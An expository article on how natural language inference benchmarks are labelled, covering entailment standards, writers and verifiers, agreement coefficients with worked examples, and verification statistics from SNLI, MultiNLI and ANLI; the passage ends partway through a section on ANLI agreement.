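# Labelling hypothesis-context pairs in several rounds: annotator agreement, label revision and the quality of natural language inference benchmarks

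## What annotators decide about a hypothesis and its context

Natural language inference (NLI) is the task of deciding how one text, the context, bears on the truth of a sentence, the hypothesis. Many researchers call the context the premise. The annotator assumes that the context is true and picks one of three labels. *Entailment* means that the hypothesis is true given the context, *contradiction* means that it is false, and *neutral* means that the context doesn't settle whether it is true or false. Collections of these pairs serve as benchmarks for language models. A model labels every pair, and its score is the share of its labels that match the ones the benchmark's makers treat as correct.

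Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, gave their crowd workers one example of each of the three labels, all for the photo caption "Two dogs are running through a field."

| Hypothesis | Label | Why |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There are animals outdoors. | entailment | Dogs are animals, and a field is outdoors. |
| Some puppies are running to catch a stick. | neutral | The dogs could be puppies and there could be a stick, but nothing in the caption settles it. |
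| The pets are sitting on a couch. | contradiction | The dogs can't run and sit at the same time. |

Entailment is directional. If the context is "There are animals outdoors" and the hypothesis is the sentence about the two dogs, the label is neutral, because the animals could be cows.

The couch example works only if both sentences are about the same dogs at the same moment, and the caption alone doesn't guarantee that. Bowman and colleagues give the example of a boat that sank in the Pacific and a boat that sank in the Atlantic. The sentences contradict each other if they describe one sinking, but the pair is neutral if there could have been two. If annotators always assumed a single event, however, a sentence about a judge's appointment to the US Supreme Court would contradict "I had a sandwich for lunch today". Bowman and colleagues therefore used photo captions as contexts and asked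 for alternative captions of the same photo, which makes the shared scene part of the task. They say this greatly reduces the problem but doesn't remove it.

The task began in 2005 as a series of research challenges called "recognising textual entailment". The first three challenges used two labels, entailment and no entailment. *The Fourth PASCAL Recognizing Textual Entailment Challenge* (Giampiccolo, Dang and colleagues, 2008) describes the move to three labels in the main task, after a pilot the year before. The test sets in these challenges had at most about a thousand pairs. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), which Bowman and colleagues released in 2015, has about 570,000. Its successor, MultiNLI, applied the same method to other kinds of text, such as letters, fiction and telephone conversations.

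### Strict consequence and everyday inference

Under the exact definition used in logic, a context entails a hypothesis if the hypothesis is true in every possible world in which the context is true. The two contradict each other if there is no possible world in which both are true. The pair is neutral if the hypothesis could be either true or false when the context is true. The meanings of the words stay the same in every world, so, as Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026) point out in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, "Tom is thin" entails "Tom is not overweight", although only because of what "thin" and "overweight" mean. "Tom is tall and thin" also entails "Tom is tall", but by its form alone, whatever adjectives are used.

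The organisers of the challenges used a looser definition of entailment. For Giampiccolo and colleagues, a context entails a hypothesis if a person with ordinary command of the language and ordinary background knowledge can infer that the hypothesis is "most likely true". In one of their contexts, the Dalai Lama calls on Tibetans to end protests against the Beijing Olympics. The hypothesis is that China hosts Olympic games, and the label is entailment, although the reader has to know that Beijing is in China.

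The strict and everyday standards agree on many pairs. In *Curing the SICK and Other NLI Maladies*, Kalouli, Hu and colleagues (2022) discuss a pair on which they differ, with the context "The woman is cutting a tomato" and the hypothesis "The woman is slicing a tomato". By the strict standard this is neutral, because she might be cutting the tomato into squares, but most people would probably call it entailment. Kalouli and colleagues add that some people would still answer neutral on common sense alone, so people applying the everyday standard don't always agree on a label.

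Annotators rarely choose between the standards, because their instructions tend to combine them. According to PASCAL's *Proceedings of the First Challenge Workshop Recognizing Textual Entailment* (2005), the hypothesis "must be fully entailed by the text", but annotators were also to accept inferences that are very probable without being certain. In the organisers' example, the context describes a shootout at Guadalajara airport in May 1993 that killed a cardinal, and the hypothesis is that he died in 1993. The organisers conceded that he could have been badly wounded and died in 1994, but they marked the pair as true because the context seems to imply that he died in 1993.

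It is hard to say how likely a hypothesis must be to count as "very probable". In the fourth challenge, one context reports that a tornado killed four people at a boy scout camp in Iowa, where dozens of scouts had gathered. The hypothesis that the tornado killed four boy scouts is labelled "unknown", the challenge's word for neutral, though many readers would have guessed that the victims were scouts. This decision is consistent with the one about the cardinal if an adult among the dead is more likely than a cardinal lingering for seven months, but then annotators were applying a probability threshold that no guideline had quantified.

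The later, much larger benchmarks kept this mixture of strict and looser criteria. SNLI's workers had to write a caption that was "definitely" true, using the original caption and "what you know about the world". Requiring certainty makes the standard stricter, but allowing world knowledge loosens it. A worker who knows how people normally cut tomatoes could follow these instructions in good faith and choose either label.

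In 2005 Zaenen, Karttunen and Crouch asked for a tighter definition of inference, with limits on how much world knowledge annotators may use and separate labels for different kinds of inference. Manning replied in 2006 that the standard should be what an ordinary careful reader would be happy to infer, and that the judges should be such readers, "not … semanticists or similar academics". Pavlick and Kwiatkowski, in *Inherent Disagreements in Human Textual Inferences*, describe this as a trade-off between a precise but perhaps impractical task and a natural but perhaps ill-defined one. They find that the field has reached no formal consensus since, though in practice it has drifted towards Manning's view.

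### Writers, verifiers and the gold label

People do two jobs in building these benchmarks. A writer receives a context and a target label and writes a hypothesis to fit them. A verifier receives a context and someone else's hypothesis and chooses a label for the pair. *Adversarial NLI* (Nie, Williams and colleagues, 2019) introduced these terms, but the division of labour is older. SNLI's roughly 2,500 writers saw photo captions but not the photos. They wrote three hypotheses for each caption, one per label, so the three labels are about equally common in the data.

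A writer starts from a label and looks for a sentence to fit it, so the label records the writer's intention, which the sentence may not fulfil. A verifier judges the label from the sentences alone. For the SNLI context "A smiling costumed woman is holding an umbrella", a writer aiming at neutral wrote "A happy woman in a fairy costume holds an umbrella". The costume might or might not be a fairy's, so neutral seems a sensible label. Of the four verifiers, two chose neutral, one chose entailment and one chose contradiction.

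To score a model, the makers of a benchmark usually turn such votes into a single gold label, which the benchmark treats as correct. In SNLI, this is the label with at least three of the five votes, including the writer's, so the gold label here is neutral. Answering entailment for the umbrella pair lowers a model's score as much as answering entailment for the dogs on the couch, although one of the five voters chose entailment for the umbrella pair.

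Benchmark designers choose how to combine votes, and depending on their rule, the same votes can lead to a confirmed label, a changed label or the removal of the pair. For the fourth challenge, three annotators judged each pair, and the organisers threw out every pair on which the annotators disagreed. Under that rule, they would have thrown out the umbrella pair. Nie and colleagues let their verifiers overrule the writer's target label.

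### Three procedures called a "round"

Researchers use the word "round" for three procedures, and anyone who mixes them up will misjudge how often people have checked a label.

A *verification round* collects further votes on an existing pair. The pair stays the same, and the new voters answer the question that its first label already answers. The four extra SNLI votes are an example; Bowman and colleagues call them "an additional round of validation". In the first challenge, the second judge saw only the context and the hypothesis, not the surrounding text that the first annotator had worked from. Such a round shows how stable a label is by testing whether other people independently choose the same one.

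A *collection round* produces new pairs. Nie and colleagues ran three of them to build Adversarial NLI (ANLI). Their writers had to find a hypothesis that fitted the target label and that a language model would get wrong, with several tries at each. After the first round, the researchers trained a stronger model, partly on the pairs they had just gathered, and the writers tried to fool it using new contexts. The first round produced about 19,000 examples, the second about 47,000 and the third about 103,000. "Round 3" in ANLI therefore refers to the strength of the model that writers had to fool, and a pair from round 3 has had no more verification than a pair from round 1. Each round included verification, but only of hypotheses that had fooled the model. Pairs that the model got right went into the training data unchecked.

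In a *review round*, people judge labels that they or others gave earlier. Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *VARIERR NLI*, had four annotators label 500 pairs, with more than one label allowed per pair, and write a one-sentence explanation for each label. At least a month later, the same four people judged whether the explanation made sense for the label in each of the 1,933 label-explanation combinations, which were anonymous and included their own. Unlike a verifier, who decides which label fits the pair, a reviewer here decides whether the reason given for a label holds up, and can accept reasons for two different labels on one pair. Reviewers have also read everyone else's arguments by then, so it would be a mistake to count their judgments as fresh votes.

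### When agreement shows that a label is right

All three procedures exist because nobody has an answer key for the labels. In *Data Annotation as Measurement*, Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec (2026) treat labelling as a kind of measurement and borrow two concepts from the social sciences, reliability and validity. A measurement is reliable if repeating it gives the same result, and valid if it correctly captures what it is supposed to capture. A bathroom scale that always reads three kilos too high is reliable but not valid.

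Agreement between annotators bears directly on the reliability of a label. Hardly anyone measures another kind of reliability, whether the same person gives the same answer on a later day. Harvey and colleagues cite a count of 56 papers that do, out of more than 80,000 in the field's main archive. Validity is harder to assess. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, warns that oversimplified or biased guidelines can produce high agreement, and that low agreement may come from real ambiguity in the material rather than from careless work. For example, if annotators were told to choose entailment whenever every word of the hypothesis also occurs in the context, they would agree almost perfectly, but they would also label "The dog bit the man" as entailing "The man bit the dog".

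The first challenge is a milder case from real data. Its two judges agreed on roughly 80% of the pairs. The organisers dropped the rest, and one of them then removed a further 13% of the original pairs as possibly controversial. Outside research groups later labelled portions of the remaining set and matched the gold labels on 91% to 96% of the pairs. That is good evidence of reliability, at least for pairs that had survived a filter designed to remove disagreement. Whether the cardinal pair deserves the label "true" is a separate question that depends on which standard of inference the labels should measure, and a logician would reject that label however many annotators chose it.

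Under the strict standard, agreement among annotators is only evidence that a label is right, as when a class of pupils all get the same answer to a sum. The everyday standard defines the right label as the one a typical reader would give, so agreement among typical readers comes close to making a label right. Arkoudas and Batzoglou call this "entailment by democracy". They think it is reasonable for studying how people use language, but object that it gives no basis for calling an inference correct. People share systematic errors of reasoning, and a model could score well by copying them.

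Pavlick and Kwiatkowski would accept much of that description, because they want models that reproduce the inferences people make in daily life. The objection is strongest when someone reads a benchmark score as a measure of logical ability. But Pavlick and Kwiatkowski say that reducing the votes to one label is appropriate only if people tend to resolve uncertainty in the same way. If half of all careful readers take cutting a tomato to mean slicing it and the other half don't, there is no typical reader for the gold label to represent. The voters are also a small sample, and they may agree because they made the same mistake. If five people all miss the word "not", their label will be wrong as a judgment of both logic and everyday inference.

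## How agreement between annotators is measured

The simplest measure of agreement is percent agreement, the share of pairs to which two annotators gave the same label. It is hard to interpret because annotators would agree on some pairs by chance. Two annotators choosing at random would match on half of the pairs if there were two labels and on a third if there were three. The judges in the first entailment challenge agreed on about 80% of the pairs, but they had only two labels, so this is less impressive than 80% would be with three.

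Chance agreement also rises when one label is much more common than the others. Artstein and Poesio, in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*, describe a task in which 95% of the items belong to one category and 5% to another. Two annotators who assign labels at random in those proportions would both choose the common one on 0.95 × 0.95 = 90.25% of the items and the rare one on 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.25%. Their expected agreement is therefore 90.5%, so annotators who agree on 90% of the items have done slightly worse than chance.

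### Cohen's kappa

Agreement coefficients correct for chance. Most of them use the same formula:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Expected agreement is the share of pairs on which the annotators would match by chance. The numerator is the agreement they reached beyond chance, and the denominator is the most they could have reached beyond chance. Perfect agreement gives 1, agreement at chance level gives 0, and agreement below chance gives a negative number.

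The coefficients differ in how they define chance agreement. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, is for two annotators. It defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each annotator assigned labels at random but used each label as often as they actually did. Artstein and Poesio give an example in which two annotators sort 100 utterances into statements and requests for information.

| | A: statement | A: request | Total |
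| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| B: statement | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| B: request | 10 | 50 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The annotators agree on 20 + 50 = 70 of the 100 utterances, so observed agreement is 0.7. A labelled 30% of the utterances as statements and B labelled 40% as statements, so by chance both would choose "statement" for 0.3 × 0.4 = 12% of them. Both would choose "request" for 0.7 × 0.6 = 42%. Expected agreement is 0.12 + 0.42 = 0.54. Kappa is (0.7 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54), or about 0.35, which means the annotators reached about a third of the possible agreement beyond chance.

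Cohen's kappa requires both annotators to label every item, and it treats all disagreements as equally serious. If one annotator uses neutral often and the other rarely, expected agreement falls and kappa rises for the same observed agreement, even though their different habits are a kind of disagreement. Scott's pi, an older coefficient, avoids this by pooling the two annotators' labels and assuming that both use each label at its pooled rate. It gives 0.34 in the example and is never higher than Cohen's kappa.

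### Fleiss' kappa, worked through

Most NLI benchmarks have more than two votes per pair, and when crowd workers do the labelling, the annotators usually change from one pair to the next. Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, is designed for this situation. It requires the same number of votes for every pair, but the votes can come from different people. Despite its name, it extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, so it pools all annotators' votes to estimate how much agreement would occur by chance.

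Suppose that three workers vote on each of six pairs.

| Pair | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Agreement on the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 1/3 |
| 5 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1/3 |
| 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 6 | 7 | 5 | |

The last column shows agreement, which is the share of matches when the three voters' labels are compared two at a time, giving three comparisons. On pair 4, only the two voters who chose entailment match, so agreement is 1/3. On pair 6, no two voters chose the same label, so agreement is 0.

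Observed agreement is the average of that column: (1 + 1 + 1 + 1/3 + 1/3 + 0) / 6 = 0.6111.

Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each label's share of all 18 votes: (6/18)² + (7/18)² + (5/18)² = 0.1111 + 0.1512 + 0.0772 = 0.3395.

Kappa is then (0.6111 − 0.3395) / (1 − 0.3395) = 0.41.

With so few pairs, a single label can change kappa considerably. If the one worker who chose neutral on pair 4 had chosen entailment, kappa would be 0.58.

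### Krippendorff's alpha and the MASI distance

Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement. Krippendorff (2011), in *Computing Krippendorff's Alpha-Reliability*, gives the general form:

alpha = 1 − observed disagreement / expected disagreement

Observed disagreement is the average difference between two votes on the same hypothesis-context pair. Expected disagreement is the average difference between any two votes in the data, whichever pairs they belong to. For ordinary labels, the difference is 0 if the votes match and 1 if they don't.

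In the six-pair example, observed disagreement is 1 − 0.6111 = 0.3889. Two votes drawn at random from the 18 without replacement match with probability (6×5 + 7×6 + 5×4) / (18×17) = 0.3007, so expected disagreement is 0.6993. Alpha is 1 − 0.3889/0.6993 = 0.44. It is slightly higher than Fleiss' kappa only because kappa assumes the first vote is replaced before the second is drawn. With 600 pairs in the same proportions, both coefficients would be 0.41.

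Alpha is more flexible than either kappa. The number of votes can vary from pair to pair, though a pair with only one vote is left out. Researchers can also choose how to measure the difference between two votes. In one of Krippendorff's examples, four annotators give 12 items values from 1 to 5, with 7 of the 48 values missing. Alpha is 0.74 if the values are treated as unordered categories, 0.82 if they are treated as ranks, and 0.85 if they are treated as points on a numerical scale. NLI researchers could place neutral halfway between contradiction and entailment, so that a split between entailment and contradiction would count as a larger disagreement than a split between entailment and neutral.

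Some projects let annotators choose several labels for one pair, so alpha needs a way to compare sets of labels. Passonneau (2006), in *Measuring Agreement on Set-valued Items (MASI) for Semantic and Pragmatic Annotation*, proposed a measure that gives partial credit for overlap:

MASI distance = 1 − J × M

J is the number of labels the two sets share, divided by the number that occur in at least one of them. M is 1 if the sets are identical, 2/3 if one contains the other, 1/3 if they overlap but each has a label the other lacks, and 0 if they have no labels in common.

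| One annotator | The other annotator | J | M | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| entailment | entailment | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| entailment | entailment, neutral | 1/2 | 2/3 | 0.67 |
| entailment, neutral | neutral, contradiction | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.89 |
| entailment | neutral | 0 | 0 | 1 |

This distance gives little credit for partial overlap. If one annotator chooses entailment and another chooses both entailment and neutral, the distance between their answers is two thirds of that for complete disagreement. Weber-Genzel and colleagues calculated alpha with this distance on their 500 pairs and found 0.35 before the review round and 0.50 or 0.69 after it, depending on whose judgments they counted.

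### Label entropy for a single pair

Kappa and alpha describe a whole set of pairs. To see how divided the votes on one pair are, researchers can use label entropy. For each label that received votes, multiply its share of the votes by the base-2 logarithm of that share. Then add up the results and change the sign:

entropy = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + p₃ log₂ p₃)

A unanimous vote has an entropy of 0 bits, and an even three-way split has the maximum of about 1.585 bits. The umbrella pair from SNLI had three votes for neutral, one for entailment and one for contradiction. Its entropy is 1.37 bits, which is close to the maximum even though neutral had a majority.

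Entropy does not depend on which labels are competing. Three votes for entailment and two for neutral give 0.97 bits, and so do three for entailment and two for contradiction, even though those labels are opposites. Entropy is also unreliable when there are few votes. Suppose 80% of all readers would label a pair entailment and 20% neutral, which is an entropy of 0.72 bits. Three randomly chosen readers would be unanimous 52% of the time (0.8³ + 0.2³), so about half of such pairs would seem undisputed.

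### High agreement with a kappa near zero

If two annotators check 100 pairs for a rare feature and each tags one pair, but not the same one, they agree on the other 98 pairs, so agreement is 98%. By chance, both would leave a pair untagged 0.99 × 0.99 = 98.01% of the time and both would tag it 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of the time, so expected agreement is 98.02%. Kappa is (0.98 − 0.9802) / (1 − 0.9802), or about −0.01.

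The same 98% can go with very different kappas, depending on how often the annotators use the tag.

| Pairs each annotator tagged | Pairs both tagged | Agreement | Expected agreement | Kappa |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 | 98% | 98.02% | −0.01 |
| 3 | 2 | 98% | 94.18% | 0.66 |
| 50 | 49 | 98% | 50% | 0.96 |

The low kappa in the top row is reasonable, although it is often called a paradox. The two annotators agree that the feature is absent from nearly every pair, but they have never agreed on a case where it is present. This doesn't show that they can't recognise the feature, because a kappa near zero for a rare tag mostly means that there is very little evidence. If their two tags had fallen on the same pair, kappa would have been 1. If neither had used the tag, agreement would have been 100% and kappa would have been undefined, because the formula would divide zero by zero.

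A less extreme imbalance can also lower alpha. In another of Krippendorff's examples, two people label each of ten items 0 or 1 and agree on six of them. Because 14 of their 20 labels are zeros, they would agree on about 56% of the items by chance, so alpha is only 0.095.

The three ordinary NLI labels are about equally common, so the agreement expected by chance stays near a third and the problem is mostly avoided. It is much worse when annotators tag pairs for particular features, most of which are rare.

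### Two experts tag the ANLI development sets

Williams, Thrush and Kiela (2020) did this kind of tagging in *ANLIzing the Adversarial Natural Language Inference Dataset* to find out which kinds of inference the pairs in ANLI require. An expert with ten years of training in linguistics tagged all 3,200 pairs in the development sets, which researchers use to check models before the final test. The scheme had 40 tags at several levels, from broad types, such as numerical inference, down to narrower ones, such as dates or idioms. The expert applied a tag only if a person would need that kind of inference to arrive at the label.

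A second expert then tagged a sample of the same pairs. The two experts counted as agreeing on a tag if both or neither had used it. Williams and colleagues reported average agreement of 92% for top-level tags (average kappa 0.34) and 75% for lower-level tags (average kappa 0.29). For one rare tag, which marks textbook forms of argument such as "if A then B; A; therefore B", agreement was 98.99% but kappa was almost zero.

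Some of these figures need correcting. The main text of that first version gives a sample of 200 pairs, but its appendix describes three sets of 100, and the version Williams and colleagues published in 2022 gives 300. The 2022 version also reverses the percentages, giving 72% for top-level tags and 91% for lower-level ones. The first version probably swapped them by mistake. The later order is far more plausible because narrow tags are rare, and annotators easily agree that a rare tag is absent.

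The published version replaces kappa with F1. For a single tag, F1 is twice the number of pairs to which both experts gave the tag, divided by the total number of times they used it. Pairs to which neither expert gave the tag do not affect the score. F1 averages 0.61 for top-level tags and 0.44 for all tags together. By both F1 and the earlier kappas, the experts agreed better on broad tags than on narrow ones, whereas percent agreement gives the opposite impression.

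Williams and colleagues also list the agreement and the number of uses for each tag, which is enough to calculate approximate kappas. The table below gives these kappas for three lower-level tags. One of the tags marks exhaustive readings, in which the reader assumes that a text's list is complete.

| Tag | Uses by main expert | Uses by second expert | Agreement | Kappa (calculated) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
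| Negation | 34 | 33 | 94.3% | 0.71 |
| Exhaustive reading | 22 | 14 | 94.6% | 0.53 |
| Idiom | 7 | 6 | 96.3% | 0.14 |

Agreement rises down the table, while kappa falls. The figures imply that the experts both saw an exhaustive reading in ten pairs, but both saw an idiom in only one. The tag for general factual knowledge has a kappa of just under 0.2, close to the kappa for idioms, even though agreement on it was only 54.8%.

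Both versions of the paper describe 50% as chance agreement. That is correct for a tag the experts use on half of the pairs, but for idioms chance agreement is about 96%. Williams and colleagues also note that their percentages are higher than those of the non-experts who labelled SNLI and MultiNLI. This comparison is weak because those annotators chose between three labels of similar frequency and would have agreed by chance on only about a third of the pairs.

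The tags may be correct despite the low kappas, because each expert may have missed some that applied. Williams and colleagues expect annotators to have different blind spots, and the second expert used more tags per pair than the first (3.0 on average against 2.3). In the first version of their paper, they planned to release every tag that either expert had used. Still, a model's reported score on the idioms in ANLI depends on which pairs one expert tagged as idioms, and a second expert would have chosen quite different pairs.

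### "Fair" and "substantial" agreement

The first version of the ANLI paper calls its kappas "fair". The word comes from a scale that Landis and Koch published in 1977, on which 0.21 to 0.40 is fair, 0.41 to 0.60 moderate, 0.61 to 0.80 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (Klie, Eckart de Castilho and Gurevych, 2024) collects several conflicting scales of this kind, including one by Banerjee and colleagues from 1999 and one that Krippendorff proposed for alpha in 2004.

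| Scale | A value of 0.34 | A value of 0.70 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Landis and Koch | fair | substantial |
| Banerjee and colleagues | poor | fair to good |
| Krippendorff | unreliable | good enough for tentative conclusions |

Krippendorff's scale requires at least 0.8 for reliable data, and he later said 0.9 would be better. Klie and colleagues call all these boundaries arbitrary and without theoretical foundation. They add that Landis and Koch had only two-way choices in mind, whereas NLI has three labels.

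A kappa threshold doesn't carry over from one task to another. Suppose two annotators each mislabel a random 10% of the items, independently of each other. If there are two equally common labels, the annotators agree on 82% of the items, because both are right on 81% and both are wrong on 1%. Agreement expected by chance is 50%, so kappa is 0.64.

If one of the two labels is correct for only 5% of the items, the annotators still agree on 82%. But each uses the rare label on 14% of the items, mostly by mistake, so expected agreement is 0.14² + 0.86² = 75.9% and kappa drops to 0.25. With three equally common labels and errors spread evenly over the two wrong ones, kappa would be 0.72. On Landis and Koch's scale, agreement is only "fair" when one label is rare and "substantial" in the other two cases, although the annotators are equally careful in all three.

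Klie and colleagues report that the thresholds work well in Artstein and Poesio's experience, and that datasets with agreement below them tend to be unreliable. But an agreement value means more when researchers compare it with values from similar tasks. What counts as sufficient agreement also "depends on the use the annotated data will be put to", as Passonneau puts it.

### How 591 dataset papers handle agreement

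Klie and colleagues also reviewed 591 papers that introduced text datasets, most of them from 2018 or later. In 298 of these, people had labelled or written the data, and about half of the 298 reported some measure of agreement.

Many of those reports would not help a reader judge the data. In 52% of cases the paper gave a number without interpreting it. Another 27% described the number in their own words, such as "high" or "substantial", and some papers called values below 0.3 reasonable. Only 16% used a published scale, and 5% compared the number with earlier studies. None of the papers that used a scale considered its limits, and several applied Landis and Koch's ranges for Cohen's kappa to Fleiss' kappa. Other papers reported Cohen's kappa although they had more than two votes per item, and ten didn't make clear which coefficient they had used. About 11% of the papers that measured agreement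 gave only percent agreement. Reported alpha values were rarely above 0.8 and mostly below 0.67.

Klie and colleagues' survey also found that, for 46% of the labelled datasets, the papers didn't clearly explain how several votes were combined into one label. Only 18% of the papers with human annotation estimated how many of the finished labels were wrong, typically by inspecting about 200 items. Klie and colleagues recommend inspecting at least 500. They cite TACRED, a dataset about relations between people, organisations and other entities. Its makers inspected 300 examples and estimated that 6.7% were wrong, but a later check of the whole dataset put the figure at 23.9%. A larger sample would probably not have closed that gap, because sampling error with 300 examples is only about three percentage points. The two groups of inspectors must have applied different standards. Klie and colleagues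 rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of the papers.

That rating is the judgment of the first author alone, who coded every paper and rechecked the codes several times, so the survey itself has no agreement coefficient. It also counts only what papers mention, and some teams may have done more than they wrote down. But the sample favours popular datasets from selective venues, and Klie and colleagues think the survey's results are, if anything, too positive.

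### What no coefficient shows

Even a correctly calculated and sensibly interpreted coefficient does not show how much annotators disagreed on each pair. A reader can't tell from the kappa of 0.41 for the six invented pairs that three of them were unanimous and one was a three-way split. Finding the disputed pairs requires going back to the votes, for instance by sorting the pairs by vote entropy.

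The votes also don't show why annotators disagree. On pair 4, two workers chose entailment and one chose neutral. The third may have clicked the wrong button, or may have had a good reason, such as that a woman cutting a tomato isn't necessarily slicing it. Kappa is the same in both cases. Klie and colleagues recommend reading disputed items and calculating agreement separately for each label and each pair of annotators. Carelessness is a likely cause when one annotator disagrees with everybody, while disagreement among all annotators about one label may come from unclear guidelines or ambiguous items. Somebody still has to read the sentences to check.

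A coefficient also does not show that the agreed labels are right, because the formulas use only whether votes match and how often each label occurs. If the three workers had misread their instructions and swapped entailment and contradiction on every pair, all 11 of their votes for those two labels would be wrong, but kappa would still be 0.41.

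## How verification rounds confirm, overrule or discard a label

Verifiers can confirm a writer's label, replace it, or fail to agree on any label. How often each happens depends on the quality of the labels, but also on how many verifiers vote, whether the writer's label counts as a vote, and which pairs the verifiers see.

### Five votes per pair in SNLI and MultiNLI

Bowman and colleagues sent 56,951 of SNLI's 570,152 pairs, about 10%, to four verifiers each. Some workers in an early batch had guessed at random, so the researchers deleted those answers and restricted the job to about 30 workers they trusted. In *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) followed the same procedure for MultiNLI, with four verifiers labelling each of 40,000 pairs, about 9% of the total. They also labelled 1% of these pairs themselves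 and paid verifiers $1 for each matching label. The payment encourages verifiers to read carefully, but also to guess what the researchers would answer.

Under the three-of-five rule, which counts the writer's label as a vote, the two datasets had similar results.

| Outcome | SNLI | MultiNLI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Majority for the writer's label | 91.2% | 92.6% |
| Majority for a different label | 6.8% | 5.6% |
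| No label with three votes | 2.0% | 1.8% |
| All five votes for one label (part of the first row) | 58.3% | 58.2% |

When annotators overrule a label, the pair stays in the benchmark with its new label. If no label gets a majority, the published files still include the pair, with a dash in place of the gold label, but researchers leave it out when they score models.

The rule favours the writer's label, because two of the four verifiers are enough to confirm it but three are needed to overrule it. In the umbrella pair, for example, only two verifiers chose neutral, and the writer's vote gave that label its majority. Individual votes in SNLI matched the gold label 89% of the time, which implies that roughly one pair in seven was decided this narrowly, with only the minimum of three votes for its gold label.

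Fleiss' kappa for SNLI is 0.70 overall, with 0.77 for contradiction, 0.72 for entailment and 0.60 for neutral. MultiNLI has no published kappa, but its annotators' votes matched the gold label 88.7% of the time, almost as often as SNLI's. The match rate varied little by type of text, from 87.1% for magazine articles to 90.1% for fundraising letters.

Verifiers checked every development and test pair in both datasets, but most of SNLI's training pairs (about 513,000) and all of MultiNLI's (393,000) have only the writer's label. If verifiers had rejected these labels as often as the ones they checked, about 45,000 in SNLI and 29,000 in MultiNLI would have failed.

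### The steps of verification in ANLI

For ANLI, Nie and colleagues sent verifiers only the hypotheses that had fooled the model. After submitting a hypothesis, the writer saw the probability the model assigned to each of the three labels. If the model's prediction matched the target label, the writer tried again, up to five times in the first collection round and ten times in the later ones. If it didn't match, the writer noted why the model might have been wrong, and two verifiers labelled the pair. Writers earned a bonus for hypotheses that fooled the model and that the verifiers then confirmed.

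In an invented example, the context is "Marta reached the station at six to meet her brother. His train was due at 6.20 but came in forty minutes late." The target label is contradiction, and the writer writes the hypothesis "Marta met her brother before seven." The train came in at seven, so the writer considers this false. The model predicts entailment, and the pair goes to the verifiers.

One verifier might agree with the writer, another might answer neutral because the brother could have caught an earlier train, and a third might overlook the delay and answer entailment. Whether the label is confirmed, overruled or discarded depends on which verifiers happen to get the pair.

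| First two verifiers | Third verifier | Result | Use of the pair |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| contradiction, contradiction | not needed | confirmed at once | training, development or test data |
| contradiction, neutral | contradiction | confirmed by the third verifier | training, development or test data |
| contradiction, neutral | neutral | writer overruled, label becomes neutral | training data only |
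| contradiction, neutral | entailment | no two verifiers agree | discarded |

Unlike in SNLI, the writer's label doesn't count as a vote. If it did, contradiction would have two of the four votes in the last row, more than either other label, but the pair is still discarded.

Overruled pairs can't enter the development or test data because those sets are supposed to contain only confirmed failures of the model. If the model predicted entailment and the verifiers overrule the writer in favour of entailment, the model was right. If they choose neutral instead, the model was still wrong, but the rule excludes the pair anyway.

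### Why verifiers confirmed only half of the model's errors

Nie and colleagues report how often the model's answer differed from the target label, and how often it differed and the verifiers then confirmed that label. Dividing the second by the first gives the share of apparent errors that the verifiers confirmed.

| Collection round | Apparent errors | Confirmed errors | Share confirmed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
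| 1 | 29.68% | 18.33% | 62% |
| 2 | 16.59% | 8.07% | 49% |
| 3 | 17.47% | 8.60% | 49% |
| All | 18.54% | 9.52% | 51% |

Without verification, the model would have appeared to fail about twice as often as it did according to the verifiers' labels. Writers could have caused this gap by mislabelling fewer than half of their hypotheses. A mislabelled hypothesis is much more likely than a correctly labelled one to look like a model error, because a correct prediction won't match the wrong label.

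Suppose writers produce 1,000 hypotheses and mislabel 100 of them, and a model judges 90% of the pairs correctly. Among the 900 correctly labelled pairs, the model makes 90 errors. Among the 100 mislabelled pairs, it gives the correct answer 90 times, but each counts as an error because it differs from the writer's label. Half of the model's apparent errors are therefore the writers' mistakes, although they mislabelled only 10% of the hypotheses. If the model's accuracy rises to 95%, it makes 45 real errors and 95 false ones, so about two thirds of its apparent errors are false.

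In ANLI, apparent model errors that the verifiers didn't confirm made up 11% of all hypotheses in round 1 and about 9% in rounds 2 and 3. These rates are close to the 8.8% of SNLI labels that a majority failed to uphold. Confirmed errors fell much more steeply, from 18% to about 8%, because the later models were stronger. As models improve, researchers therefore have less reason to trust an unverified pair that the model seems to get wrong.

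An unconfirmed label may still be correct. Verifiers make mistakes too, and in the example of Marta's brother there are reasonable arguments for both contradiction and neutral.

The error rates also show that verifiers confirmed only about 6% of ANLI's 162,865 training pairs. They confirmed roughly 16,000 pairs in total, but 6,400 of these went into the development and test sets, which left about 9,700 for training. For most of the other training pairs, the model gave the label the writer intended, and no verifier saw them.

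Nie and colleagues tested what verification adds to training by comparing equal amounts of verified and unverified data. Models learned much more from the verified pairs, and in the later rounds those trained on unverified pairs performed at chance level. Better labels may not be the main reason, though, because the verified pairs had also fooled a model, so it learned something new from them.

### Agreement on pairs that had already passed

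Nie and colleagues also report two measures of agreement for each round. One is Fleiss' kappa among the writer and the first two verifiers.

| Collection round | Kappa | Verifiers' agreement with the writer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.72 | 86.1% |
| 2 | 0.69 | 84.6% |
| 3 | 0.68 | 83.9% |

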